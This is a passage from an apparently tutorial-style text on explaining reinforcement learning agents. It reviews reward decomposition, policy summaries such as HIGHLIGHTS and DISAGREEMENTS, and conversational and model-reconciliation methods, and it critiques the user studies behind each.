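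Explaining an agent's actions by reasons can mislead listeners, because they draw further conclusions from the reasons. If Anne wants the key, we expect her to look for it when it has moved, ask where it is, and stop looking if the door turns out to be open. These expectations are fairly reliable for people but not for a learned agent, as the example of the moved key shows. Such explanations can also obscure who is responsible. *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles* warns that a company might describe a crash as if the car had made a human decision, drawing attention away from the car's designers.

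The objection about further conclusions seems the more serious, but explanations by goals can still be true. Whether they are depends on whether the agent keeps heading for the supposed goal when its surroundings change, which can be tested. An explanation by goals is misleading for a viewer who has to decide whether to trust the agent in a different grid, though it is good enough for one who will only ever see the original.

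### Splitting the reward into types

Reward decomposition avoids guessing at the agent's desires by using the rewards that it was trained on. In a racing game, for example, a car might swerve to get closer to the finish or to avoid an obstacle, and a single Q-value for swerving would not tell a viewer which. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, therefore have the designer label the reward by type, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each. The ordinary Q-value is their sum:

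Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where c runs over the reward types. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total. To explain why it preferred one action to another, the program subtracts the Q-values type by type. A positive difference is a reason for the agent's choice, and a negative one is a reason against it.

The grid world has two types of reward, the exit and the coin. Going left is worth 7.29, all from the exit, and going down is worth 4, all from the coin. Going left instead of down changes the exit reward by +7.29 and the coin reward by −4, so the agent gives up the coin for the exit. A viewer who expected the agent to take the coin can see from these differences why it didn't.

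With many types, the list of differences becomes too long to be useful. The video game Dota 2, for example, has been used to train agents with a reward made up of more than ten types. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list to a minimal sufficient explanation. The following numbers are invented. A delivery robot takes a corridor rather than a shortcut through a loading bay:

| Reward type | Corridor | Loading bay | Difference |
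|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered | 20 | 14 | +6 |
| Collisions | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Noise | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| Battery use | −9 | −2 | −7 |
| Lateness | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| Total | 5 | 0 | +5 |

The disadvantages of the corridor add up to 7 + 1 = 8. The program then adds the advantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds 8. The parcel alone gives 6, and the parcel and collisions together give 11, so the program stops there and leaves out noise.

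The program also selects the disadvantages that show why both advantages were needed. It sets aside the smaller advantage, which leaves 6, and looks for the fewest disadvantages that add up to more than 6. Battery use alone comes to 7, so the program leaves out lateness. The user would learn that the corridor uses more battery, but that a better chance of delivery and fewer collisions make up for it.

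This rule has some support from psychology, although Juozapaitis and colleagues do not derive it from there. Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni asked people to rate or produce explanations of what someone else had done. When the explanations cited likes and dislikes, people favoured those that were simple and made the action rational. A minimal sufficient explanation has both properties, since it contains the fewest advantages that justify the choice. When the explanations cited what the person knew or believed, only whether they made the action rational seemed to matter. The rule does not account for what is abnormal or new to the listener, and it will mention battery use in every explanation if that is always the largest penalty.

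Reward decomposition explains what rewards the agent expects from an action, but not how the action leads to them. A viewer might ask why the agent went left rather than right. Both actions lead to the exit and neither leads to the coin, so the only difference is +1.39 for the exit. The explanation "Going left is better for reaching the exit" is correct, but it doesn't mention the key or the locked door. Ruggeri extends the method by adding when the agent expects each reward. The viewer could then see that the exit is four moves away by one route and six by the other, but not why.

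The method requires a reward that divides into types that mean something to the user. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, some types are easy to understand, such as the penalties for crashing and for using fuel. Others are shaping rewards, which designers add to help the agent learn by giving it partial credit, for example for keeping the craft level. A bar for a shaping reward shows something that the agent was trained to seek but that nobody wanted for its own sake. Saulières's survey of explanations includes 10 works on single actions that describe the expected outcome as a reward, often by this method, and 16 that describe it as a state.

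### Values that describe a different policy

The separate Q-values must describe what the agent will actually do. An earlier algorithm, HRA, takes the obvious approach of training each one by ordinary Q-learning, as if its own type of reward were the only one. In the grid world, the Q-value for the coin is then calculated as if the agent will always head for the coin, and the Q-value for the exit as if it will always head for the exit. Taking either one ends the game, so the two Q-values cannot both describe what the agent will do.

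Suppose that the agent has the key and stands on square 3, next to the exit. HRA would arrive at these values:

| Action on square 3 | Exit | Coin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, through the door | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Left, back to square 2 | 8.10 | 3.60 | 11.70 |

The agent turns back because from square 2 it could still reach the coin or the exit. On square 2, going right again has the highest total for the same reason, so the agent walks back and forth between the two squares forever. The explanation for each step left would be that it brings the agent closer to the coin, even though the agent never takes the coin.

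Juozapaitis and colleagues saw the same thing in CliffWorld, a grid with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. Their HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. The separate values showed that it expected to collect the gold later as well as the treasure, even though taking the treasure would end the game. The explanation exposed the fault, but it took an expert to recognise the fault from it.

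The algorithm by Juozapaitis and colleagues makes one change to how the values are updated. It finds the next action with the highest total value across reward types and uses that action for every type. In the grid world, the coin's value for going left is then zero, because an agent that goes left ends up at the exit. The researchers prove that each value converges to the correct one for the best policy when the values are stored in a table. In CliffWorld, the neural-network version learned values close to the true ones. The researchers intended their interface for RL experts, and others tested the idea on the public.

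### Reward bars and saliency maps

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward decomposition on 124 people at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken a course in AI, though about half of the participants studied engineering and 78% had played at least ten hours of strategy games. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four objects on a map. The agent gained points for damage to enemies and lost points for damage to its friends or itself.

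For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did and, depending on their group, an explanation. One group saw reward bars, which showed the Q-value of each possible attack for each of six reward types. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's values. The researchers made these maps by altering one property of an object at a time, such as its health, and measuring how much the values changed. A third group saw both, and the fourth saw neither. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

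Only the group that saw both types of explanation scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed the combination, but their other comparisons make this less clear. Everyone who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored significantly higher than everyone who did not (p = 0.012), while the same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). The bars may therefore account for much of the benefit. However, each comparison includes the group that saw both types, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much the bars help on their own.

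Better descriptions of the agent did not come with reliably better predictions. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over time. At three decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate and people with none were the most accurate. Some of those with both tried to use everything they had seen, while a participant with no explanation correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. At every decision, having both explanations also added more time than the two types added separately, combined. People with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other groups together.

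The bars also showed that the agent expected heavy penalties for damaging its friends even when it was attacking an enemy, although by then it attacked friends only if it had no other choice. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed this, and one wrote that the agent seemed afraid of what might come next.

The penalties came from the training algorithm, SARSA, which learns the value of the policy the agent follows while it is still exploring. During training, the agent sometimes attacked friends at random, and its learned values still reflected the risk of such accidents after the random moves had stopped. Juozapaitis and colleagues criticise SARSA for this reason. The participants were still right about the agent, because it used these values to choose its attacks. "Afraid" was a fair summary of the values, but it did not show that the danger came from the agent's own random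 attacks during training.

### Experiential Explanations

Reward bars leave the user to compare numbers and work out what they mean. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) turn a similar division of the reward into sentences, without changing how the agent itself learns. They train additional networks, called influence predictors, alongside the agent. Each learns from the same moves but receives only one source of reward, such as the goal or a dangerous object:

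U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward from source c, and the other symbols are the same as in Q-learning. The bars around r_c make penalties positive, so U_c measures how strongly a source affects a given place, whether the source is good or bad.

When a user asks why the agent didn't take another action, the program simulates the agent's route and a route that starts with the action the user asked about. It averages each influence along each route and puts the differences into a template. In one example, the agent goes the long way round a wall, and the user learns that on the shorter route it would "fear" falling down the stairs. The user can act on this, for example by blocking off the stairs.

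The formula has the same structure as the HRA update. Each predictor calculates values as if the agent will head straight for that predictor's source of reward. This is reasonable for a goal, but for a danger the predictor measures how quickly the agent could reach it, not how likely the agent is to do so. In the main experiment the discount factor for the predictors was 0.5, so a dangerous object with a penalty of 1 has an influence of 1 when the agent is one move away, 0.5 at two moves and 0.25 at three. "Feels safer" therefore means "stays further away", which may still be part of the agent's reason, because an agent that explores at random near a danger will sometimes step on it, much as the SARSA agent sometimes hit its friends.

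Since the predictors don't choose the agent's actions, Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked how well the predictors matched the agent's choices. They added each action's positive influences and subtracted its negative ones, and the action with the highest total was the one the agent took 72% of the time. Agreement rose to 83% where at least one influence was above a threshold of 0.1, and it passed 90% at higher thresholds. The explanations are more trustworthy near goals and dangers than elsewhere.

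The researchers tested the explanations on 81 people, split into four groups of about 20. Participants saw a small grid where the agent could go up or down around coloured shapes to reach a green square, and they predicted which way it would go. The researchers rigged the first round so that the dangerous shape was always on the route the participant chose, which gave everyone a wrong prediction to correct. Participants then saw the correct answer, with an explanation if their group received one, and made two more predictions with the same shape still dangerous. The comparison groups saw a map of the agent's values, the average Q-value of each route, or only the correct answer.

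| Explanation | Both predictions correct | Described as useful |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 86% | 81% |
| Average Q-values | 67% | 48% |
| Map of values | 63% | 32% |
| None | 55% | |

Experiential explanations did significantly better than no explanation, but not significantly better than the other two types. With groups this small, the gap between 86% and 67% is about four people. The researchers made the second column by sorting participants' written comments. Participants also found experiential explanations significantly easier to understand than either alternative, and more satisfying and complete than the map, but did not rate them highest for trust.

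Alabdulkarim and colleagues also applied the method to Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, where the agent gathers materials and makes tools to mine a diamond. They trained 15 influence predictors, for sources such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe and losing health. Over nine runs with the same agent and map, the combined influences differed from the agent's own value for each situation by about 3% on average. The comparison did not cover the agent's choice of action. They report no results from people for this game, so the evidence that the explanations help comes from a grid with two sources of reward and two possible routes.

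Even there, it is hard to tell which part of the explanation helped. Unlike the Q-values and the map, the experiential explanations said in words which shape was dangerous, and this was the one fact participants needed for their next predictions. The explanations also contrasted two routes and described one as feeling safer. One participant asked what made purple circles feel safer than blue squares, which the explanation had no information to answer, although its wording prompts the question. Including a group that read only "the agent avoids blue squares" would have shown whether the contrast and the talk of feelings added anything.

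## Showing examples of behaviour from which people infer the policy

Most of the methods so far explain a single action. People also learn what someone is like by watching what they do, without asking for reasons. A program can let people learn about a trained agent in the same way by choosing a few moments of its behaviour to show them. Such a selection, called a policy summary, is a global explanation, but viewers themselves have to infer the policy from the examples. *Summarizing agent strategies* argues that summaries save people effort because they show the agent in a range of situations, so nobody has to think of a question about each one.

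### How people learn from examples

The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people understand actions by planning in reverse, working back from the actions to the goals and beliefs that would make them sensible. Someone who watches the grid-world agent pass up the coin and fetch the key can infer that it values the exit more than the coin, and can use this to predict what it will do in a different grid. Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms do something similar by calculating which rewards would make the observed behaviour the best choice.

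People can also predict an agent's behaviour from similar situations, without any idea of its goal. According to the exemplar theory of Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer, people classify a new object by its similarity to objects they remember. A viewer who applies this method to an agent expects it to do what it did in the most similar situation she has seen. Imitation learning is the computer version of this method, and maps situations directly to actions.

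Some examples teach people more than others, whichever way they learn. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) mentions a distinction between doing a task and showing someone how to do it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that people demonstrating a task to a robot will perform it less well than they could when this conveys the objective better. Policy summaries are more limited because they only select which parts of the agent's behaviour people see, without changing it.

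### HIGHLIGHTS

Sports scouts make videos of a player's key moments to show what the player can do. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wrote a program that does this for RL agents. It looks for states in which the choice of action matters most, and measures the importance of a state by the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

On its way to the exit, the agent in the five-square grid world passes through four states:

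| State | Q-values of the possible moves | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Square 2, no key | Left 7.29, right 5.90, down 4 | 3.29 |
| Square 1, key in hand | Right 8.10 | 0 |
| Square 2, key in hand | Left 7.29, right 9, down 4 | 5 |
| Square 3, key in hand | Left 8.10, right 10 | 1.90 |

The second visit to square 2 comes first, because taking the coin there would mean giving up an exit only two moves away. The first step left, which a newcomer is more likely to find puzzling, comes second. A state shown on its own would not help much, so the program also shows the moves before and after it.

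In Amir and Amir's experiments, the program selected five clips of 40 states each from 50 games of Ms Pac-Man. Whenever a new state was more important than the least important one in the summary, its clip replaced that state's clip. The five most important states may all look alike, so they also tested a version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two, which leaves room for less important states of other kinds.

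The importance formula uses the agent's own Q-values, which may be wrong. After the first successful run in the earlier Q-learning example, only the step through the door has a value above zero, so square 3 would be the only state with any importance. Amir and Amir warn that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people would consider important. They add that the formula may make little sense when there are many actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one. Some later studies subtract the second-best Q-value instead. In the grid world, this ranks square 3 first, with an importance of 1.90, although few people need to be shown that an agent with a key walks through the door.

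### Choosing the better Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents then scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose one agent to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice. Every participant compared all three pairs of agents with three types of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, random clips, and the first clips from the agent's play.

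The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The first clips were especially misleading about the weakest and strongest agents, apparently because the strongest made turns early on that looked risky. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of training. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS did better than random clips in all three comparisons. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better still for the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart. Its summary of the weakest agent showed a ghost catching Pac-Man, which participants often mentioned.

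Participants' confidence did not follow their accuracy. In the first experiment, they chose between the 400-game and 2,000-game agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. In the second experiment, confidence did not differ between these two types of summary in any comparison, even though accuracy differed. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary was sufficient because they don't know what it left out. If so, asking viewers how sure they are will not reveal whether a summary has misled them.

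Viewers also can't tell from a summary how often the events in it happen. A clip of Pac-Man being caught looks the same whether it happens in every game or in one of fifty, and people who treat highlights as typical will misjudge the agent. Amir and Amir recommend that summaries convey how likely each state is. The way moments are selected also biases the summary. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes moments chosen by importance as representative of the agent's best performance, and adds other criteria meant to show its limitations.

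### Choosing examples for a modelled viewer

HIGHLIGHTS takes no account of what viewers will conclude. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) assumed that people who watch a self-driving car infer its reward function, and chose examples that would lead them to infer it correctly.

Their simulated car had a reward made up of five features, including its closeness to another car and its acceleration, each multiplied by a weight. The modelled viewer knows the features but not the weights. She considers many possible sets of weights, θ, and updates their probabilities after each example:

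P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(example 1 | θ) × P(example 2 | θ) × …

The program picks the one of 21,216 traffic situations in which the car's behaviour would most increase the probability of the true weights, then picks the next in the same way. A cautious car and an aggressive one behave alike on an empty road, so people learn nothing from that example. They can see how a car trades safety against speed when it has to merge next to another vehicle.

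The same reasoning applies to the grid world. Suppose a viewer knows that the exit is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, but not what the coin is worth. When the agent goes left for the key, she learns that the coin is worth less than 7.29. When it later passes the coin with the key in hand, the state HIGHLIGHTS ranks first, she learns nothing new, because this shows only that the coin is worth less than 9. She could learn more from a program that can change the grid. If the exit is nine moves away, the agent still heads for it, because 10 discounted over eight steps is 4.30. If the exit is ten moves away, it is worth 3.87 and the agent takes the coin. These two examples show that the coin is worth between 3.87 and 4.30.

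This works only if the viewer reasons exactly. For a viewer of the driving task who did, the program needed only one example, because every other set of weights it considered would have produced a slightly different drive. People can't detect differences that small, so Huang and colleagues tried five models of approximate viewers, who still consider a set of weights possible if the best drive under those weights is close enough to the one they saw. The models differed in how they measured closeness, for example by the distance between the two paths or by the difference in reward.

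The researchers then showed people the chosen examples and tested them on six new situations. For each situation, participants picked the car's behaviour from four options and rated their confidence, which raised their score if they were right and lowered it if they were wrong. The final sample was 161 people after exclusions. Of the five approximate models, only the one that ruled out weights by the distance between paths did significantly better than the exact model (p = 0.025). Huang and colleagues chose it for this comparison because it had scored best in the same experiment, so the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence. The model did not do significantly better than eight randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23).

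Participants who saw the car use one strategy in a type of situation, such as speeding up to merge in front of another vehicle, but never saw it brake and merge behind, tended to assume that it always merged in front. They did worse on the missing strategy than people who had seen no merging at all, so one-sided examples can be worse than none. Examples chosen using the best model beat random situations only after the researchers added examples to cover every strategy, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, without correction for the number of tests). Randomly chosen examples that covered every strategy did not produce a significant improvement (p = 0.159).

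Huang and colleagues conclude that reward inference doesn't fully explain how people generalise from a robot's behaviour. People may partly copy the actions they have seen, or first guess the strategy and then fill in the details.

### When viewers infer in a different way

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, tested what happens when a summary is made for the wrong kind of viewer. They made one type of summary for viewers who infer the agent's rewards and another for viewers who imitate, which means predicting that the agent will do what it did in similar states. In simulations, programs standing in for the viewers usually predicted the agent's actions much better from the type of summary made for their way of inferring than from the other type.

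They then gave the summaries to 147 people, who each predicted nine of the agent's actions in states they had not seen. Some people saw an agent choose among four drug treatments for a simulated HIV patient. This version used bar charts of six measurements and disguised the medical names. Others saw an agent move over a grid of coloured tiles, where only the colours affected the reward.

| | HIV treatment | Coloured grid |
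|---|---|---|
| People with the summary for imitation | 45% | 38% |
| People with the summary for inferring rewards | 33% | 37% |
| Programs with the matching summary | 67–78% | 78–100% |
| Programs with the other summary | 33% | 11–22% |
| Guessing | 25% | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described some form of imitation, such as looking for similar charts, and only one described inferring a goal. As expected, people did significantly better with the summary made for imitation. Few of them could have known what a treatment does to the measurements, and it is hard to infer a goal without knowing what the actions achieve.

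In the grid, 27% of participants described inferring rewards and 15% described imitation, while the other descriptions were too vague to classify. The type of summary made no significant difference, even among those who inferred rewards. Those participants predicted the agent far better than the imitators (66% correct compared with 27%), but the groups were small, with 20 and 11 people. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told that only colour mattered. So even a model that correctly describes how a viewer reasons can be wrong about which features she notices.

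This makes it risky to build a summary around one theory of how people infer a policy, because the theory may hold for one task but not another. Lage and colleagues suggest finding out how particular users reason and fitting the summary to them. More recent work still models the viewer. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025), for example, proposes a fully Bayesian way to choose which demonstrations to show.

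### Showing where two agents disagree

Summaries made separately for two agents can be a poor basis for choosing between them. For example, the original grid-world agent and the one with a discount factor of 0.5, which goes straight for the coin, differ only in what they do without the key. HIGHLIGHTS might show the first agent carrying the key past the coin and the second taking the coin without a key. The viewer would not learn that the second agent would also walk past the coin if it had the key, since the exit would then be worth 5 to it.

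*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) describes a program called DISAGREEMENTS that finds differences between two agents' behaviour. One agent, the Leader, plays while the program checks what the other, the Disagreer, would do in each state. When their choices differ, the program lets the Disagreer play on for a few moves, then brings it back to follow the Leader. The agents later swap roles, because the Leader determines which states come up.

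Many disagreements don't matter. Two cars may overtake a third on different sides and end up in the same place. The program therefore ranks disagreements by where they lead:

Importance = |V(Leader's last state) − V(Disagreer's last state)|

V is the sum of the two agents' estimates of how good a state is, after the estimates are put on a common scale. A disagreement scores highly if one agent reaches a state that both estimate to be good and the other reaches a state that both estimate to be bad.

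In the first of two experiments, 74 people tried to pick the better player of Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The best of the three agents scored 110,000 points on average, and the others 55,000 and 50,000. Participants who saw disagreements chose the better agent significantly more often in all three comparisons than participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. One HIGHLIGHTS clip showed the best agent hopping back and forth between logs, and participants described it as indecisive in several comments. The disagreement videos also showed both agents on the same screen, while HIGHLIGHTS showed each agent in a separate video, so part of the advantage may have come from the display.

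The second experiment asked 45 people which of two cars gave more priority to a goal, such as speed or keeping its distance. Showing disagreements helped significantly in one of the two comparisons, mostly because all the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it in the bottom lane. The type of summary did not significantly affect confidence or satisfaction in either experiment. The Frogger result supports showing disagreements when the viewer's task is to compare agents, but it is weaker evidence that disagreements give people a better idea of each agent's goals.

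### Adding reward bars or words

A policy summary shows what an agent does in selected states, and reward decomposition shows which types of reward it expects there. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) combined the two in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They compared states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS with randomly sampled ones, each with and without bars showing the expected rewards. Participants saw still images when the bars were included and short videos otherwise. They then judged the agents' priorities, for example whether a car put speed ahead of changing lanes. The analysis included 127 people for a highway simulation and 159 for Ms Pac-Man.

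Reward bars improved people's judgements in both environments. Without the bars, HIGHLIGHTS was better than random sampling only in Ms Pac-Man. With the bars, the choice of states made no significant difference overall, although it may have helped when an agent's preferences were close:

| Agent | Random | HIGHLIGHTS | Random with bars | HIGHLIGHTS with bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car that slightly preferred speed to changing lanes | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
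| Pac-Man that slightly preferred ghosts to ordinary pills | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

These are the shares of correct answers. For the car, the 95% intervals of the two groups with bars overlap, so the benefit of the combination is uncertain.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars suited the task unusually well, because participants had to rank the same reward types that the bars displayed. In Ms Pac-Man, the researchers also decided the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which are what the bars show. They say these values reflect the agent's true decision-making. The agents do use the sum of the values to choose actions, but the researchers trained them with HRA, and the separate values HRA learns need not match the rewards an agent will actually collect.

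Again, better performance did not lead to higher ratings. In the highway task, confidence and satisfaction were similar in all four groups. In Ms Pac-Man, the group with randomly sampled videos was less satisfied than the others. People with reward bars answered more accurately than people with HIGHLIGHTS videos but were no more satisfied.

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) replaces the clips with a written summary of the agent's policy, produced by a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. A written summary can state a pattern that viewers would otherwise have to piece together from several clips. Experts found that the summaries agreed well with human analyses, and 75.5% of participants in a large study preferred them to summaries made of demonstrations. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), the comparison was with HIGHLIGHTS. The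 preference for text does not show that people understood the agent better. In the studies of HIGHLIGHTS, disagreements and reward bars, participants' opinions were a poor guide to their accuracy. Readers of a written summary also have to trust the language model's conclusions about the agent, whereas viewers of a clip see the agent's behaviour and draw their own conclusions, which may be wrong.

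### What examples leave out

Lage and colleagues describe a policy summary as a non-causal description of behaviour, unlike the answers people expect to why-questions. A clip of the grid-world agent fetching the key doesn't show whether the designer rewarded reaching the exit or picking up keys. More clips can rule out some possibilities, but the viewer still has to supply the reason herself, and she may settle on a wrong one that fits everything she saw.

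The other gap is that HIGHLIGHTS can select only from states that came up in its simulations. A summary made from the usual grid would never show the agent walking to the key's usual square after someone has moved the key. Huang and colleagues could use inferred rewards to predict their car's behaviour in new situations because the car always calculated the best drive for its reward weights. A trained policy may not choose the best action for its rewards in a new situation, as the failures of the coffee-making agents showed.

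## Explaining in conversation and fitting the explanation to the listener

A viewer who draws the wrong conclusion from the clips in a policy summary gets no correction from them, but someone explaining the agent in person could ask what she thinks is happening and correct her. The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that causal explanation is a form of conversation. On his account, the explainer has to find the cause of an event and also resolve a puzzle in the listener's mind by telling her something she doesn't already know.

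### The same question from two people

The philosopher Paul Grice described four rules, or maxims, that people expect each other to follow in conversation. They should say only what they have good grounds to believe (quality), say as much as the other person needs and no more (quantity), keep to what is relevant (relation), and be clear and orderly (manner). Hilton applied the maxims to explanations. A program that explains an agent can't follow the maxims of quantity and relation by examining only the agent, because how much to say and what is relevant depend on the listener.

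Suppose Maya and Tom watch the agent in the five-square grid world go left from square 2, and both ask why it didn't take the coin. Maya has seen that the door is locked but doesn't realise that the key opens it, so she thinks the coin is the only reward within reach. Tom knows what the key does but thinks the exit is worth 5 rather than 10. The two moves have these values:

| | Left | Down to the coin | What the person is missing |
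|---|---|---|---|
| In the real grid | 7.29 | 4 | |
| In the grid as Maya understands it | 3.24 | 4 | The key opens the door |
| In the grid as Tom understands it | 3.65 | 4 | The exit is worth 10 |

Maya and Tom have the same foil in mind, but they need different answers. Maya thinks the agent can't get to the exit, so telling her that the exit is worth 10 won't help. Tom already knows that the key opens the door, so telling him that won't help either. In a grid this small, an explainer could mention both facts. But a newcomer to StarCraft might be missing dozens of facts, and an explanation that covered them all would be far too long.

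To fit its explanation to the listener, a program needs a model of her. It can build one by talking to her, or by watching what she does and inferring what she believes.

### A protocol drawn from recorded conversations

Philosophers and computer scientists had designed several models of explanatory dialogue, but mostly without checking them against real conversations. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, started from transcripts instead. They collected 398 explanation dialogues:

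| Source | Speakers | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists' interviews | Two people | 118 |
| Chatbot transcripts | A person and a program | 85 |
| Question-and-answer sessions on Reddit | Many people on each side | 50 |
| Supreme Court transcripts | One explainer and several questioners | 145 |

The researchers labelled passages by hand with 17 codes, such as "why question", "explainee acknowledges explanation" and "counter argument". They then grouped the codes and worked out which kinds of passage followed which. From this they built a protocol, a set of rules for who may say what at each point.

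A dialogue begins with a question. The explainer can answer it or ask what the person means. After an explanation, the person can accept it, ask a follow-up question or dispute it. Disputing it starts an argument within the explanation, in which each side can support its claim, counter the other's or concede. When the argument ends, the speakers return to the explanation, which can contain several arguments. The dialogue can end when the person accepts the explanation, or right after the explanation, without any sign that she has understood it.

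In the grid world, a program following the protocol could respond to "Why did it go left?" by asking whether the viewer had expected it to take the coin. If she says yes, the program can explain that the key opens the door to the exit. If she then objects that the coin is much closer, the program can reply that the exit is worth more even after the delay. Because the program asks what she expected, it doesn't have to guess the foil, and her objection shows what she still doesn't accept.

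Including arguments is the most useful way the protocol departs from simple question and answer. But people may argue less when they explain things than the transcripts suggest, because more than a third of the dialogues come from court, where questioners challenge explanations as part of their job.

Madumal and colleagues tested the protocol with 14 participants, who produced 101 dialogues, and concluded that it could closely follow conversations between people and an agent. *Explainable Agency in Intelligent Agents* (Madumal, 2019) describes the setting as a competitive game in which the agent helped one player by predicting the opponent's strategy and explaining its predictions. The test also showed that the protocol can't handle several dialogues running in parallel. Matching the structure of a conversation is a modest standard for success, because a conversation can follow the protocol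 and still leave someone confused.

The protocol also doesn't include a model of the listener. Madumal and colleagues wrote it in a framework that includes commitments, the claims each speaker has taken on during the dialogue. They left this part undefined because they couldn't observe commitments in the transcripts. The protocol specifies which kinds of reply are allowed, but a program that follows it needs another method to track what Maya has learned and decide what to tell her next.

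### Model reconciliation in planning

One such method comes from planning, where a program works out a sequence of actions from an explicit description of the task instead of learning by trial and error. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues proposed it in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). Their program has its own description of the task and an estimate of the person's. A plan that is best under the program's description may look foolish under the person's. The program explains the plan by finding and presenting the smallest set of corrections to the person's description that would make the plan best there too.

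The program only has to tell Maya that the key opens the door. If she also thinks the coin is worth 6, the program can leave that mistake uncorrected, because going left is still better at 7.29. If she thinks the coin is worth 8, the program has to correct that too. It includes a fact only if the fact changes whether the plan makes sense to this listener, which is close to what the maxims of quantity and relation require.

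The smallest correction can leave people agreeing with the agent for the wrong reasons. Suppose Tom thinks the exit is worth 5 and the coin 3. He then values going left at 3.65 and the move looks sensible, so the program has nothing to explain. If he later learns that the coin is worth 4, the agent's move will puzzle him. Chakraborti and colleagues also define a longer type of explanation that remains valid whatever else the person learns.

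A model-free agent has no description of the task to compare with the person's. A designer could supply one, such as a causal graph, but the corrections would then make the person agree with the designer's description, under which the agent's policy may not be optimal. Model reconciliation also assumes that an estimate of the person's beliefs is available, although obtaining it may be the hardest part.

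### Inferring which rewards a person has overlooked

Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, infer part of that estimate from behaviour. Their method, RARE, is for a robot that works on a task with a person and knows the full reward function. If the person makes poor moves, RARE assumes she is acting sensibly but doesn't know about some of the rewards.

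In one example, entering the top left cell of a grid brings a reward of 10 and entering the top right cell brings 100. A person who heads for the top left probably doesn't know about the larger reward. For each combination of rewards that she might know about, RARE computes a policy and checks how well it predicts her moves. With n rewards, there are 2ⁿ combinations.

The program then decides whether to say anything. It treats her knowledge as a hidden part of the situation and an explanation as an action that changes it, so it speaks when the expected improvement in her play is worth the interruption. To decide what to say, it simulates how she would continue with her current knowledge, then repeats the simulation, each time adding one reward to what she knows. It picks the addition that would help her most and explains it in the form "If you do this, you will fail the task there, because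 of that." In the example, telling her about the top right cell raises the result from 10 to 100.

Two details of the paper would weaken the method if a programmer followed them literally. One is the formula for converting the fit between moves and hypotheses into probabilities:

P(hypothesis i) = exp(Lᵢ) / Σ exp(Lⱼ)

Here Lᵢ is the probability of the person's moves under hypothesis i. If her moves have a probability of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under the other, the formula returns only 69% and 31%, whereas Bayes' rule with equal starting odds gives 90% and 10%. Over a long sequence of moves, every Lᵢ may become tiny, and the formula then gives all the hypotheses almost equal probabilities. The printed algorithm also never updates the best result found so far, which is probably a slip, so it selects the last reward that would help her rather than the one that would help most.

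A more basic limitation is that RARE attributes every mistake to a misunderstanding of the rewards. Maya and Tom would both go for the coin, so RARE would infer that neither knows about the exit's reward. Telling them about it would help Tom but not Maya, who is mistaken about what the key does.

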